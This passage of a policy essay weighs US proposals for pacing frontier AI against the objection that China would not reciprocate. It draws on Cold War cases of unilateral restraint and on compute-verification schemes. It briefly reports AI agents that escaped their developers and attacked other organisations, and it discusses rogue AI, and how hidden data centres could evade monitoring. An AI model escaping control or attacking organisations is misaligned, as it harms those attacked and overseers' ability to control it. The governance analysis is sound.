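*Inducing Cooperation by Groups and Individuals* (Lindskold and Collins, 1978) tested the idea in the laboratory, where 32 groups and 32 individuals played 30 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma against a programmed opponent. For some the opponent followed GRIT, and for others it played tit for tat or made deceptive announcements. Lindskold's experiments generally favoured GRIT, though his players had far less to lose than a government does. President Kennedy knew Osgood's book, according to the Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, and in 1963 he tried something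 very like GRIT.

### Kennedy's halt and the moratorium before it

An earlier halt to nuclear testing ended badly. In March 1958, just after the Soviet Union finished a series of tests, its leader, Nikita Khrushchev, announced that it would stop testing. The United States and Britain kept testing into the autumn, and by early November all three countries had stopped, without a treaty or inspections. At the end of 1959, President Eisenhower said that the United States was free to resume testing but would give notice first. Negotiators seemed close to a treaty in 1960, until the Soviet Union shot down an American spy plane that May.

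The Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing in September 1961. A blog on the Kennedy presidency, *JFK Announced Nuclear Test Ban Agreement 52 Years Ago Tonight* (2015), counts 31 Soviet tests in 90 days, including the largest bomb ever exploded. A series of that size takes months to prepare, so Soviet engineers were probably preparing it while their diplomats were still talking. The United States resumed underground tests within weeks, and Kennedy reluctantly approved new atmospheric tests in April 1962.

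On 10 June 1963, in a speech at American University, Kennedy announced new talks in Moscow and said the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. The Soviet government broadcast a translation of the whole speech and let newspapers reprint it, according to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. On 20 June the two governments agreed to set up a hotline. On 25 July they and Britain agreed on a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

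This is the best-known success for GRIT, but Kennedy's halt was not the only cause. Khrushchev had written to Kennedy seven months earlier that the time had come to end nuclear tests "once and for all", according to American University's *JFK's AU Speech* (2013). He had also agreed to the Moscow talks before Kennedy spoke. The New York Times called this the "big new fact" in the announcement, according to the New Zealand Press Association's *Test-Ban Talks in Moscow Agreed*.

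The treaty also required little of either side, since both had just finished large series of tests and could continue testing underground. Because it did not cover underground tests, it did not need on-site inspections, the issue that had blocked earlier talks.

The sociologist Amitai Etzioni found in *The Kennedy Experiment* that the year's many friendly gestures had more psychological than military effect, and that neither country gave up anything that limited its later choices. The thaw faded by autumn because hopes had run too high, West Germany was objecting, and Kennedy's administration was thinking about the next year's election.

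### Gorbachev's unanswered moratorium

On 28 July 1985 the new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, announced that the Soviet Union would stop nuclear testing from 6 August until the end of the year, and for longer if the United States stopped too. He extended the halt several times, and it lasted about 19 months. *Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust* (Bidgood and Revill 2026), a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, reports that the United States carried out more than 20 tests in that time.

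The United States refused to join Gorbachev's moratorium on nuclear tests partly because the Soviet Union had broken an earlier one in 1961. Jack Matlock, later the American ambassador in Moscow, recalled that officials had resolved "never to be taken in again". Gorbachev had also told Reagan about the moratorium only a day before he announced it publicly, which looked to them like a bid for publicity. In December 1985 Gorbachev offered to admit American inspectors, according to Time, but Reagan still refused. FBIS (1986), the American government's foreign-broadcast monitoring service, judged that Gorbachev's extension of the moratorium in August 1986 was aimed mainly at Reagan's critics in Western Europe and the United States.

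Reagan's other reason, the one most relevant to China, was that the Soviet Union was near the end of a cycle of new weapons while the United States was in the middle of one. He told reporters that the Soviets had finished their tests, so under a mutual halt "we would then not be able to catch up to them". He suspected that the side proposing the halt wanted to keep an advantage. A Soviet document from 1986 gives this some support, since it discusses how test limits could hold back American work on space-based weapons. Chinese commentators have made almost the same complaint about Amodei's proposal.

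The moratorium had later effects. American and Soviet experts met six times between July 1986 and July 1987 to discuss testing. The two countries jointly measured test explosions in 1988 and ratified two older testing treaties in 1990. The political scientist Alan Collins argued that Gorbachev's persistence began to wear down Western distrust. In October 1991 Gorbachev announced another moratorium, which prompted members of Congress to propose an American one. The American moratorium became law a year later, and Bidgood and Revill write that the United States has observed it ever since.

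China took longer to stop testing. It carried out seven more nuclear tests after the American law passed, the last in July 1996, then announced its own moratorium and signed the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty that September. China was well behind the two superpowers in nuclear weapons and seems to have exploited their restraint for almost four years to finish modernising its arsenal before it reciprocated. China could respond to an American AI slowdown in the same way, with its companies matching the best American models before they slowed down.

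### The withdrawals of 1991

On 27 September 1991 President George H.W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons and take tactical nuclear weapons off its surface ships and attack submarines. These weapons were meant for use on or near a battlefield. He would do this whatever Moscow did, though he invited it to take similar steps. Gorbachev announced comparable measures eight days later, and Bush and the new Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, went further in January 1992. The American nuclear stockpile fell by half between 1990 and 1994, according to *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991-1992* (Koch 2018).

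No rival has answered American restraint faster than the Soviet Union did in 1991, but the conditions were unusually good. Hardliners had tried to overthrow Gorbachev that August, and Bush feared that the Soviet government might lose control of its nuclear weapons. Moscow was short of money, and its analysts expected large savings from cutting its arsenal. The Los Angeles Times' *Bush Acted to Help Gorbachev Control A-Arms* reported at the time that Gorbachev had been urging many of the measures for years. Bush gave up little, because precise conventional bombs could by then serve most of the purposes of short-range nuclear weapons. Even so, many senior Soviet officials doubted that the offer was genuine and had to be persuaded to agree to a positive reply.

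Neither country wrote the promises into a treaty. Corin notes in *Presidential Nuclear Initiatives* that neither side could verify them. Washington also implicitly kept the right to put tactical nuclear weapons back on ships in a crisis, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives (PNIs) on Tactical Nuclear Weapons at a Glance*. Russia never adopted all of Bush's suggestions, and no treaty limits such weapons today.

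### Nixon's renunciation and the secret Soviet programme

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon gave up biological weapons without asking for anything in return. His science advisers had told him that they were slow, unreliable and of little use on a battlefield, and he had a large nuclear arsenal for deterrence. He kept chemical weapons, which his officials valued more. The United States began destroying its biological weapons in 1971 and invited the Soviet health minister to visit a converted laboratory.

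The diplomatic response was good. The Soviet Union had insisted on a single treaty covering both chemical and biological weapons, but in 1971 it accepted a separate treaty on biological weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts on 5 August, and in April 1972 they signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspection system.

The Soviet Union then secretly expanded its germ-weapons programme, much of it inside an apparently civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed the deaths on tainted meat. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after a senior scientist defected in 1989, and Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that it had existed.

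American restraint may not have caused the Soviet military to cheat, because the military may never have believed the restraint was real. A leading Russian scholar later told Western researchers that Soviet officers would have rejected American assurances whatever the United States did to prove them. Officers who thought the Americans were cheating could see their own programme as defensive. Nixon's decision still left the United States safe, because its nuclear weapons could deter a biological attack.

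### Anti-satellite tests

The only recent case with China as a main rival concerns space. In April 2022 the United States promised not to destroy satellites in tests of missiles launched from the ground. Such tests leave debris that endangers everyone's satellites. China's 2007 test created over 3,500 trackable pieces, and more than 2,500 were still in orbit 18 years later, according to the Secure World Foundation's *Continuing the Destructive DA-ASAT Missile Test Moratorium*.

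Thirty-seven other countries joined the United States in promising not to conduct destructive anti-satellite missile tests. China, Russia and India, the only other countries that have shown they can carry out such a test, did not. In December 2022, 155 states voted for a UN General Assembly resolution against these tests, while China and Russia voted against it and India abstained (SpaceNews, 2023).

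The promise gave up very little, because it confirmed what had been implicit American policy since 2008, according to SatNews' *Secure World Foundation Applauds U.S. Government Policy Regarding ASAT Testing* (2022). China and Russia had a rival proposal, a draft treaty on weapons in space. The Stimson Center's *Shifting Out of Neutral* reports that Washington had opposed it without offering an alternative. The vote therefore shows that Beijing would not endorse an American rule, but not that it planned more tests. China is last known to have destroyed a satellite in its 2007 test, fifteen years before the American promise.

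Tong Zhao, a specialist on Chinese nuclear policy who contributed to Bidgood and Revill's study, thinks Moscow and Beijing now oppose an arms control idea more when Washington proposes it than when a third country does. He also notes that China now announces some missile launches in advance, though it refuses a formal agreement with the United States to do so. Beijing may be more willing to restrain itself on its own than under an agreement with Washington.

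### What the statistics say about action and reaction

The usual mathematical model of an arms race comes from Lewis Fry Richardson, a British scientist. Suppose one country has x weapons and its rival has y. The first country's arsenal changes at the rate

ky − ax + g.

Here k is how strongly a country reacts to its rival's weapons, a is how much the burden of its existing weapons holds it back, and g covers everything else, such as ambition or pressure from its own arms industry. In the long run, the country's arsenal x stops changing at x = (ky + g) / a, where y is the rival's arsenal. If the rival cuts 100 weapons, the country eventually cuts 100k/a. With k = 0.02 and a = 0.2, it cuts only ten.

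Aboughoushe's *A micro approach to mathematical arms race analysis* reports that most mathematical studies found no action-reaction race between the superpowers, and that domestic forces overwhelmingly drove both countries' arms purchases. This undermines Brown's remark as much as the case for restraint, since a country that hardly reacts to its rival won't build more or less because the rival cuts.

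These studies track arsenals and budgets over many years, so they could miss a response to a single offer. *Three-Way Street* (1990), by Joshua Goldstein and John Freeman, examined day-to-day diplomacy between the United States, the Soviet Union and China, and found more reciprocity. Both results could hold if leaders readily return friendly gestures but change their weapons programmes mainly for domestic reasons. For China, matching an AI slowdown would be more like changing a weapons programme, which is harder than returning a gesture.

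### What separated the answers

| Act | Did the side that went first have a lead to spare? | Could the rival see it? | What did it give up? | What did the rival's leaders want? | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet test halt, 1958 | No | Large tests only | Tests its engineers still wanted | Less protest over fallout | Matched within months; Moscow broke it in 1961 |
| Kennedy's test halt, 1963 | Yes | Yes | Little | A test ban | Treaty in 45 days |
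| Nixon on germ weapons, 1969 | Yes, in nuclear weapons | Partly | Weapons of little use | Progress on nuclear talks | Treaty, then secret violation |
| Gorbachev's test halt, 1985 | No | Mostly | Little, in American eyes | To finish new weapons | Refused |
| Bush's withdrawals, 1991 | Yes | Partly | Little | Savings and similar cuts | Matched in 8 days |
| Anti-satellite pledge, 2022 | Yes | Yes | Almost nothing | A different treaty | Refused |

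Six cases are too few to separate these conditions statistically, but the rival's existing aims seem to explain its response better than anything else in the table. Khrushchev wanted a test ban before Kennedy spoke, and Gorbachev had proposed many of the 1991 cuts himself. In those cases, an American move helped a willing rival act sooner. No case clearly shows restraint changing the aims of a rival that wanted to keep going, though Gorbachev's persistence may have softened American distrust.

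States could offer restraint more easily when they gave up little of military value, but this didn't guarantee that rivals would reciprocate, as the anti-satellite pledge shows. Bidgood and Revill advise states that want rivals to reciprocate to choose measures that involve sacrifice and are hard to reverse, and to take them when both sides are at similar stages of modernisation. The 1991 withdrawals were partly hard to reverse, because each side destroyed some of its weapons, but the American military sacrificed little.

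Setting a deadline doesn't seem to have made much difference to how rivals responded. Gorbachev's halt to nuclear testing began with an expiry date, and Reagan kept testing. In March 1986 Gorbachev replaced the date with a promise not to test until the United States did, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Won't Test A-Arms if U.S. Doesn't*, but the White House said that its position had not changed. Kennedy had made a similar open-ended promise about atmospheric tests in 1963 and got a treaty.

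### Where AI differs

An American slowdown would meet only some of these conditions. The United States has only a short lead. A nuclear power can still deter an attack with fewer weapons than its rival, which is why Nixon could safely give up germ weapons and why Osgood's steps were safe. American companies that fell behind in AI would have no equivalent protection, although their larger stock of chips would help them recover.

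If China responded as slowly as some of the rivals in the table, the American lead could therefore run out first. If American companies stopped and waited as long as Gorbachev did, Chinese companies would catch up before the wait was half over, by the earlier nine-month estimate. If they slowed to half speed instead, a six-month American lead would last only a year, even if China gained nothing from copying. That is long enough for a response as quick as those of 1963 and 1991, but not for one as slow as China's in 1996.

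Frontier training is also much more valuable to the companies and governments involved than germ weapons were in 1969 or short-range nuclear weapons in 1991. The 1963 treaty could be a model for a narrower approach, stopping only the most alarming kind of work. Recursive self-improvement is a candidate, since even Gao Wen, who opposes a general slowdown, would restrict systems that can rewrite their own goals. But no instrument can detect an AI system improving its successor, whereas each side could detect the other's atmospheric tests from a distance.

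The biological weapons case is the closest warning for AI. Germ weapons and AI both depend on skills and equipment with many peaceful uses, and a government can hide forbidden work inside an ordinary-looking organisation. Most of the Soviet programme stayed secret for well over a decade, but it did not change the balance of power. A secret AI project could change the balance of power within a year if it gained a decisive advantage, though it would need far more equipment than a germ laboratory.

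In all of these cases, a government was also restraining a weapons programme that it controlled. Bush drew up his withdrawals in three weeks with only a few officials, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *25 Years Ago Today a President Changed Nuclear Policy Forever* (2016). To slow frontier AI, an American president and Xi would each have to restrain several competing companies. Some Chinese policy advisers are privately interested in pacing, but Xi hasn't written anything like Khrushchev's letter and no Chinese leader has asked for a slowdown, so the United States would probably have to begin without a partner who already wanted one.

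## Proposals that tie American restraint to Chinese restraint

The fifth premise is that no workable terms could make restraint mutual. Since late 2025, Americans who want a slowdown have proposed several sets of terms, which differ mainly in the order of events. Some would have the United States slow a little before China agrees to anything. Others would have it slow only after both governments sign. Still others would first build the means to slow and decide later whether to use them.

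The oldest of the main proposals is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in November 2025. MIRI is an American group that fears superintelligence would kill everyone. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario built around an American-Chinese deal called Plan A, appeared in July 2026, followed by the employees' letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Amodei published his first essay on pacing in September, and the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank in Washington, published *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* the same month.

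| Proposal | What it limits | Who moves first | What starts or ends the restraint | If China does not follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' letter | Nothing yet | The US government, by backing work on tools | Left open | Little changes, since nobody has slowed |
| Center for American Progress | Nothing at first | Both governments, in talks | A threat that both have defined in advance | Other countries, companies and civil groups keep talking |
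| Amodei | The rate at which companies improve their models | American companies, then other democracies | The American lead sets the maximum | Chip controls continue and the slowdown stays shorter than the lead |
| Plan A | Compute and the capabilities of new models, for about a decade | Both countries together | Progress in safety research | No deal, or monitors catch the cheating |
| MIRI's treaty | Training and research that lead towards superintelligence | All parties together | Ends when superintelligence can be built safely | The treaty fails, because superintelligence built anywhere threatens everyone |

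### Building the tools without using them

The blogger thezvi points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* that the signers of the employees' letter asked only for mechanisms that could be used later, though people often describe the letter as a call to slow down now. The signers wanted Washington to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI research, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Their reason was that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone.

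Fortune (2026) described the wording as careful and slightly vague, perhaps because Washington had recently restricted new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The signers didn't say what a government should limit, or by how much. This probably helped them gather support, since supporters of a treaty and supporters of a modest limit on the pace of AI development could both sign. The number of signatures grew from 1,134 on the first day to more than 1,300.

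The tools the letter requests would not slow AI development unless someone used them, and the signers fear that AI research could soon accelerate beyond human control. The best defense of the letter is that building the tools would not reduce the American lead, so someone who believes all of the first four premises could still agree to the request. This makes the letter the easiest of the five proposals to defend against the China objection, though it does the least about the risk in the meantime.

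IFP's *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D* examines the signers' reasoning. IFP finds good evidence of rapid progress towards fully automated AI research, but much less evidence of how much this would speed up AI or how dangerous it would be. It still supports some preparation, partly because a public backlash against AI could otherwise lead to crude measures such as broad bans on new data centres. IFP also recommends that countries with national AI institutes work together on ways to verify what AI developers are doing.

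According to *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), the verification technology for Plan A needs one to two years of development. The plan's deal begins in 2029, so work on the technology would have to start by 2027 or 2028, even if politicians had not yet decided to slow AI development.

### Agreeing on a trigger

The Center for American Progress wrote its proposal for Bessent's talks with Chinese officials in September. It wanted the two governments to define a "genuine security threat" from frontier AI serious enough to require a slowdown. They could start with a narrow definition and widen it over time. The think tank also asked for an emergency line for safety warnings, a regular working group on pacing, a joint commitment to publish research on aligning and controlling AI, and a statement by Trump and Xi.

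The phrase "genuine security threat" comes from a post that China's state broadcaster, CCTV, published before the talks. Many observers took the post as a signal of two conditions from Beijing. The two sides would have to separate real threats from "merely technological competition", and Washington would first have to prove that any rules would bind American companies too, for instance by having outsiders audit Anthropic.

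The Center for American Progress thinks the United States has mostly met the second condition, because state attorneys general are investigating OpenAI and Illinois will require independent audits of frontier models from January 2028. That seems generous, since a single state's law, with audits more than a year away, is weak evidence, and the Trump administration was keeping its framework for reviewing American models secret when the think tank wrote. But Washington could meet the condition without giving up any of its lead by publishing the framework and supporting audits.

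Agreeing on a definition is harder. China's latest safety framework treats foreign export controls as a risk inherent in AI, while the US government regards them as a legitimate part of the competition. The Center for American Progress admits that either side could always find a reason to reject a definition. A narrow one might still work, because both governments have reason to fear AI agents that escape their developers and attack other organisations, as OpenAI's did in July. The think tank suggests that American officials open the talks with a technical briefing on that attack and let the Chinese side ask questions.

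It also argues that the two governments don't need to trust each other, because self-interest is enough. The Communist Party cares most about staying in power, and a rogue AI that caused chaos across China could threaten its rule. The party probably thinks such an AI is more likely to come from an American company rushing to release a model than from a Chinese one. If so, Beijing has its own reason to want a trigger that applies to American companies.

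One part of the proposal, publishing research on alignment and control, would help even if only the Americans did it. Chinese developers could use the research to make their open-weight models safer, and Americans would benefit too. This is a kind of restraint, because the United States would give up exclusive use of the research, some of which could also make Chinese models more useful.

### Slowing inside the lead

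Amodei proposes that American companies start before China agrees to anything. Outside evaluators with access similar to an employee's would work inside each company and check that it kept its safety promises. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common standards and limits on the pace of development. Some of this coordination is legally difficult and would need government support. Finally, the United States and other democracies would try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments while keeping chip controls. Amodei says these steps needn't happen strictly in order. Anthropic has already begun working with embedded evaluators.

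Amodei was more pessimistic in an earlier essay, where he wrote that if companies in democracies slowed down, authoritarian countries would keep going, and that he couldn't see how anyone could convince them to stop. In June 2026, his *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed mandatory testing and a government power to block dangerous models, and left stricter measures for later. His November essay calls for a legal limit on the speed of recursive self-improvement, but he still thinks that pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable".

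He would start small with China. According to The Indian Express, he suggests agreements that ban AI assistance with biological weapons and require companies to test powerful models before release. A mutual limit on the speed of AI self-improvement could follow. The newspaper reports that he opposes American companies slowing down unilaterally while Chinese ones are free to advance. But his plan has the Americans slow down before China has promised anything, and he relies on the American lead and the chip controls to make this safe.

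The plan has a timing problem. Amodei thinks widening the American lead over the next three to five years could make it easier to negotiate limits with China later, but he also warns that AI agents could do enormous damage within six to twelve months. If serious limits on China had to wait for the wider lead, several more generations of Chinese and American models would come out first. He would presumably answer that narrow agreements can begin now and that American companies can slow down in the meantime. But using up the whole present lead would gain only about half a year, well short of the year or two he wants.

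It's also unclear why China would accept limits once it had fallen further behind. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees with Amodei that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but asks how China would react if America gained the overwhelming advantage Amodei wants. In the formal model of a race between unequal rivals, a longer lead made the trailing side less willing to match a pause. Amodei could reply that the model leaves out pressure. A China short of chips might accept limits in exchange for relief from the controls, but only if Washington were willing to relax them at some point.

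Others object to how Amodei talks about China. Falcucci, in *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, accepts that export controls may be sound but thinks it unrealistic to expect China to negotiate after Amodei calls it a "grave danger". Falcucci would put more weight on what both sides stand to lose, as in the Cold War talks on limiting strategic arms. Changing the framing would be easy because the terms could stay the same, but it would do little about the chip controls, which were among Beijing's main complaints.

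Amodei also has a commercial interest in his plan. Karpf (2026) argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei shouldn't set the pace of an industry in which his company is winning and preparing to go public. Beijing can dismiss the plan more easily because it comes from a competitor of Chinese companies. Amodei's best defence is that he wants outside evaluators and legislation, so that Anthropic would not judge its own compliance.

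In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, a critique of the November essay, thezvi says that Anthropic is still racing to superintelligence in order to pull other companies towards better safety practices. Amodei concedes in a footnote that a company can do this without being in the lead, though less effectively. If so, Anthropic could slow down more than it has and keep some of this influence.

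### Slowing first and inviting China to follow

The United States could also slow down at once and use the time to negotiate, as the Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026) proposes. It treats a slowdown as a precondition for international safeguards rather than their result. The time would go into checks against secret development, independent tests for dangerous abilities, and shared monitoring of incidents. Companies would first make voluntary pledges, with binding rules and an international enforcement body to follow.

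This approach resembles Osgood's GRIT and Kennedy's halt to atmospheric nuclear tests, and it is the most exposed to the China objection. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) supports a slowdown but argues that a unilateral one wouldn't work because of the incentives it gives the other side.

The risk depends a lot on the size of the first step. Suppose American companies train at half speed for three months and China carries on as before. The American lead shrinks from six months to 4.5. Washington can then renew the slowdown if China has responded and end it otherwise. The Soviet replies of 1963 and 1991 both arrived well within three months. If Washington renewed the slowdown without any response, the lead would be down to three months after half a year.

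A short trial would therefore give up little, but three months is too short for much safety research, and Beijing might see so small a sacrifice as a gesture. The trial would mainly show whether China is interested. It would work better if Washington told Beijing in advance what response would count as reciprocating. Otherwise the two governments could disagree at the end about whether China had done so.

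### Agreeing first and slowing together

How long a slowdown should last depends on how long it takes to make AI safe, and the proposals differ more on this than on China. Amodei thinks another year or two would greatly reduce the risk. The AI Futures Project would delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, and MIRI's researchers think a halt might have to last decades. A ten-year delay is about twenty times the present American lead, so no country could delay that long alone. People who expect safety research to take that long need an agreement with China, whatever they think of its intentions.

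Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* calls Plan A an arms control deal. The United States and China would regulate frontier AI together so that neither had to worry about the other cutting corners. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project told Axios, in *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026), that he wants development to take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year". Buteau, in *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast*, lists the main tools as chip tracking, data centre monitoring, audits and controls on large training runs. AI research would become transparent, and other companies and countries would be allowed to catch up to near the frontier.

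Plan A would let AI systems improve rapidly in the early 2030s, then stop for several years at about the level of a human genius while researchers worked on alignment. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, told 80,000 Hours that economic output might still double every year (*AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*). He calls Plan A the "least bad plan" he knows of.

Both countries would have to put nearly all their chips under joint supervision, with a target of tracking 98.5% of them. If that target applied to the world's current stock of 17.1 million H100-equivalents, about 257,000 could go untracked, three times the capacity of Huawei's Horinger data centre. According to the plan, untrackable computing power could also become feasible within about ten years, which would limit how long the deal could work.

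Critics accept that the plan is detailed but think its details are about the wrong things. The post *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* calls it half a deal, because it explains in detail how to make compute visible but not how the two countries would make decisions. Both governments could know where every chip was and still disagree about whether a model was safe enough to train. They may be unable to settle decision rules years ahead, before anyone knows what the models will be like, but they would at least need a rule for what happens when they disagree. If training stops by default, either government could block the other, and if it continues, the deal might restrain nobody.

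Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, doubts that either country could carry out the plan. An American president would have to control private companies and data centres, and Congress and the courts could both stand in the way. Friedman also warns that AI could further concentrate power in China's party-state. The White House did use existing law to take two Anthropic models off the market in June, so a president has some power over AI companies. But the removal lasted for weeks, and Plan A would have to survive several presidential elections. *AI 2040* presents the plan as a recommendation rather than a prediction, and considers it plausible enough to aim for.

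MIRI's proposed treaty is stricter. The published version (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2026) would use legal bans and several kinds of verification to stop research that leads towards superintelligence. It would also ban research that makes the treaty harder to verify. This could presumably cover methods of training powerful models with far fewer chips, since a small cluster is easier to hide. The ban would restrict what scientists may study, even if they never built a large model.

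The researchers acknowledge that the treaty would give up the American lead, risk exposing secrets to inspectors, and hurt industry and financial markets. They accept this because they think racing to superintelligence is worse. In a talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, one of the treaty's proponents said that a plan to race ahead of China leaves only "a couple months" to solve every safety problem. Six months is a better estimate of the lead, but that is still far too short for anyone who thinks the work could take decades. People who think a year or two is enough would see the treaty as giving up a valuable lead for little extra safety.

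Scher and colleagues think their agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, though advances in AI could weaken it. They admit that the political will is missing. In a poll that josefely cites, 64% of Americans said AI is developing too fast, but respondents weren't asked whether they would give up the lead over China. Still, public opinion could shift quickly after a serious accident, and having a finished draft of the agreement would then save months of negotiation.

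### What the two governments have agreed

The official talks are much less ambitious than any of the treaties. After Xi's visit to Washington in September, the White House announced a Super Intelligence Dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange due by November. The two governments also agreed on a channel for warning each other about incidents. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) notes that the White House did not define an incident. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that it was unclear what kinds of notice each side would give.

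On paper, this gave the Center for American Progress two of its five requests, an emergency line and regular talks, but not the most important one, a definition of a threat that would require both countries to slow down. Without a definition, either government could decide that its own accidents didn't qualify and stay silent. If the OpenAI attack of July happened again, Washington could reasonably call it a private company's problem, and Beijing could reasonably say it should have been warned.

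The Trump administration has also ruled out much of what the treaty writers want. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, said the dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". At the November summit in Shenzhen, Trump said the United States opposed any "globalist regulation" of superintelligence, according to VOA. The fifth premise is usually a claim about China, but Washington is now at least as much of an obstacle to Plan A or MIRI's treaty as Beijing is.

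Bessent has softened his language a little. In September he said that the United States couldn't pause because China wouldn't. In November he told the National Committee on US-China Relations, an American non-profit group, that the two countries should show how to combine competition with responsible leadership. He expected them to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Exchanges on testing could help with a later slowdown, because the two governments would need a common way to judge which models are dangerous.

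Trump and Xi also agreed in Shenzhen that humans must always be involved in military decisions made using AI. The only source for this is Bessent, who told the television channel CNBC about it, and VOA found no written statement that mentions it. The promise goes further than the two countries' November 2024 agreement that decisions about nuclear weapons should not be delegated to AI. Neither government has said whether an officer who approves a machine's recommendation in five seconds would be involved enough. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on what the machine recommends.

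None of these arrangements commits either country to train its models more slowly, delay a release or limit its compute. China could therefore respond to an American slowdown by speeding up without breaking any of them. They would help a slowdown mainly because they already give officials from both countries a forum where one side could make an offer and the other could answer it in private.

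## Checking that a rival has slowed, and the time left to respond

When asked about pausing dangerous AI development, Vice President JD Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), a technical paper on monitoring data centres, quotes his answer. His doubt would matter less if each government could see what the other was doing and had time to react. The fifth premise, that no workable terms could make restraint mutual, is largely a claim that they couldn't see this or wouldn't have time to react.

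### What outsiders can see without asking

In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) distinguish unilateral checks, which need no help from the country being checked, from cooperative ones, in which that country helps prove it is keeping its word.

| Method | Needs China's consent? | What it shows | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | No | Large data centres | What the chips are doing |
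| Spies, intercepts and defectors | No | Secret projects | Slow and unreliable |
| Tests of released models | Not for open-weight models | What a finished model can do | Models that companies keep private |
| Chip sales and production records | Partly | How many chips a country owns | Smuggled and Chinese-made chips |
| Electricity records | Yes | Large, steady power use | Factories can look the same |
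| Inspection of declared data centres | Yes | Chips and staff on the site | Undeclared sites |
| Checks on declared training runs | Yes | Whether a run followed the rules | Undeclared sites |

Satellites can spot large data centres because chips turn their electricity into heat, and removing that heat takes conspicuous cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) estimate in *How to Catch a GPU* that a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers that look out of place on so small a building. A site a tenth that size uses the same kind of cooling as a hospital or supermarket, and a hundred H100-equivalents fit inside a shipping container. One program for finding data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed every one below. Chinese chips should be easier to find than this suggests, because 10 megawatts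 would run only about 5,000 H100-equivalents at the power use of Huawei's Horinger site.

These limits apply to sites that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten think outsiders couldn't rule out a concealed site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though the larger size would be hard to hide. Suppose a hidden site had 10,000 H100-equivalents, each running at a third of its rated speed of about 10¹⁵ operations a second. It could repeat the largest training run behind any Chinese model released by October, about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, in ten weeks. A real project would take longer, because developers run many experiments before a final training run.

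Satellite images also can't show who is using a data centre. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI's warning that the user may remain unknown even after a perfect analysis of the building. A Chinese company could stop training in a data centre and serve customers there instead, or do the reverse, without changing anything a satellite can see.

Counting chips is a useful cross-check. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. They think further work could reduce the number of untraced chips to perhaps a million. New chips are easier to follow, because TSMC makes nearly all advanced processors and only three companies make high-bandwidth memory at scale.

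But that advantage is smallest in China, where inspectors would need access to SMIC's factories. Koopmanschap and Barten propose halting production at any factory that inspectors can't track, which Beijing would probably not accept after years of trying to make its own chips. The wide range of Epoch AI's smuggling estimate also shows how imprecise the count is today.

### What needs China's help

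Inspectors could start visiting declared data centres now. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates these visits as feasible with current technology, but they take a lot of staff and can't provide continuous monitoring.

Proving what the chips have computed is harder. Harack and colleagues judge that governments couldn't verify rules on data-centre computing today, but probably could after a few years of serious work. One of their schemes would work roughly as follows:

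1. Equipment on the data centre's network produces a short code for each piece of data that passes through. The code reveals nothing about the data, but the operator can't later swap in different data without the code failing to match.
2. The operator later sends the real data and program code to a neutral data centre that both countries have built and inspected.
3. Computers there confirm that the data match the codes, check whether the training run followed the rules, and report only the answer.

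Harack and colleagues think engineers might design, build and install this kind of equipment within months, though doing it at scale needs more research. Adding new security features to AI chips would take years and might need help from both Nvidia and Huawei.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, warn that a verification system is only as strong as its weakest part. For a slowdown, that part is probably undeclared computing, because even perfect checks on declared data centres give no information about secret ones.

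A slower pace is also harder to check than a full stop, though governments would accept it more readily. If an agreement banned all large training runs, inspectors could check that the chips were switched off or only serving customers. A speed limit like Amodei's would allow some training, so inspectors would have to judge how much progress each run made.

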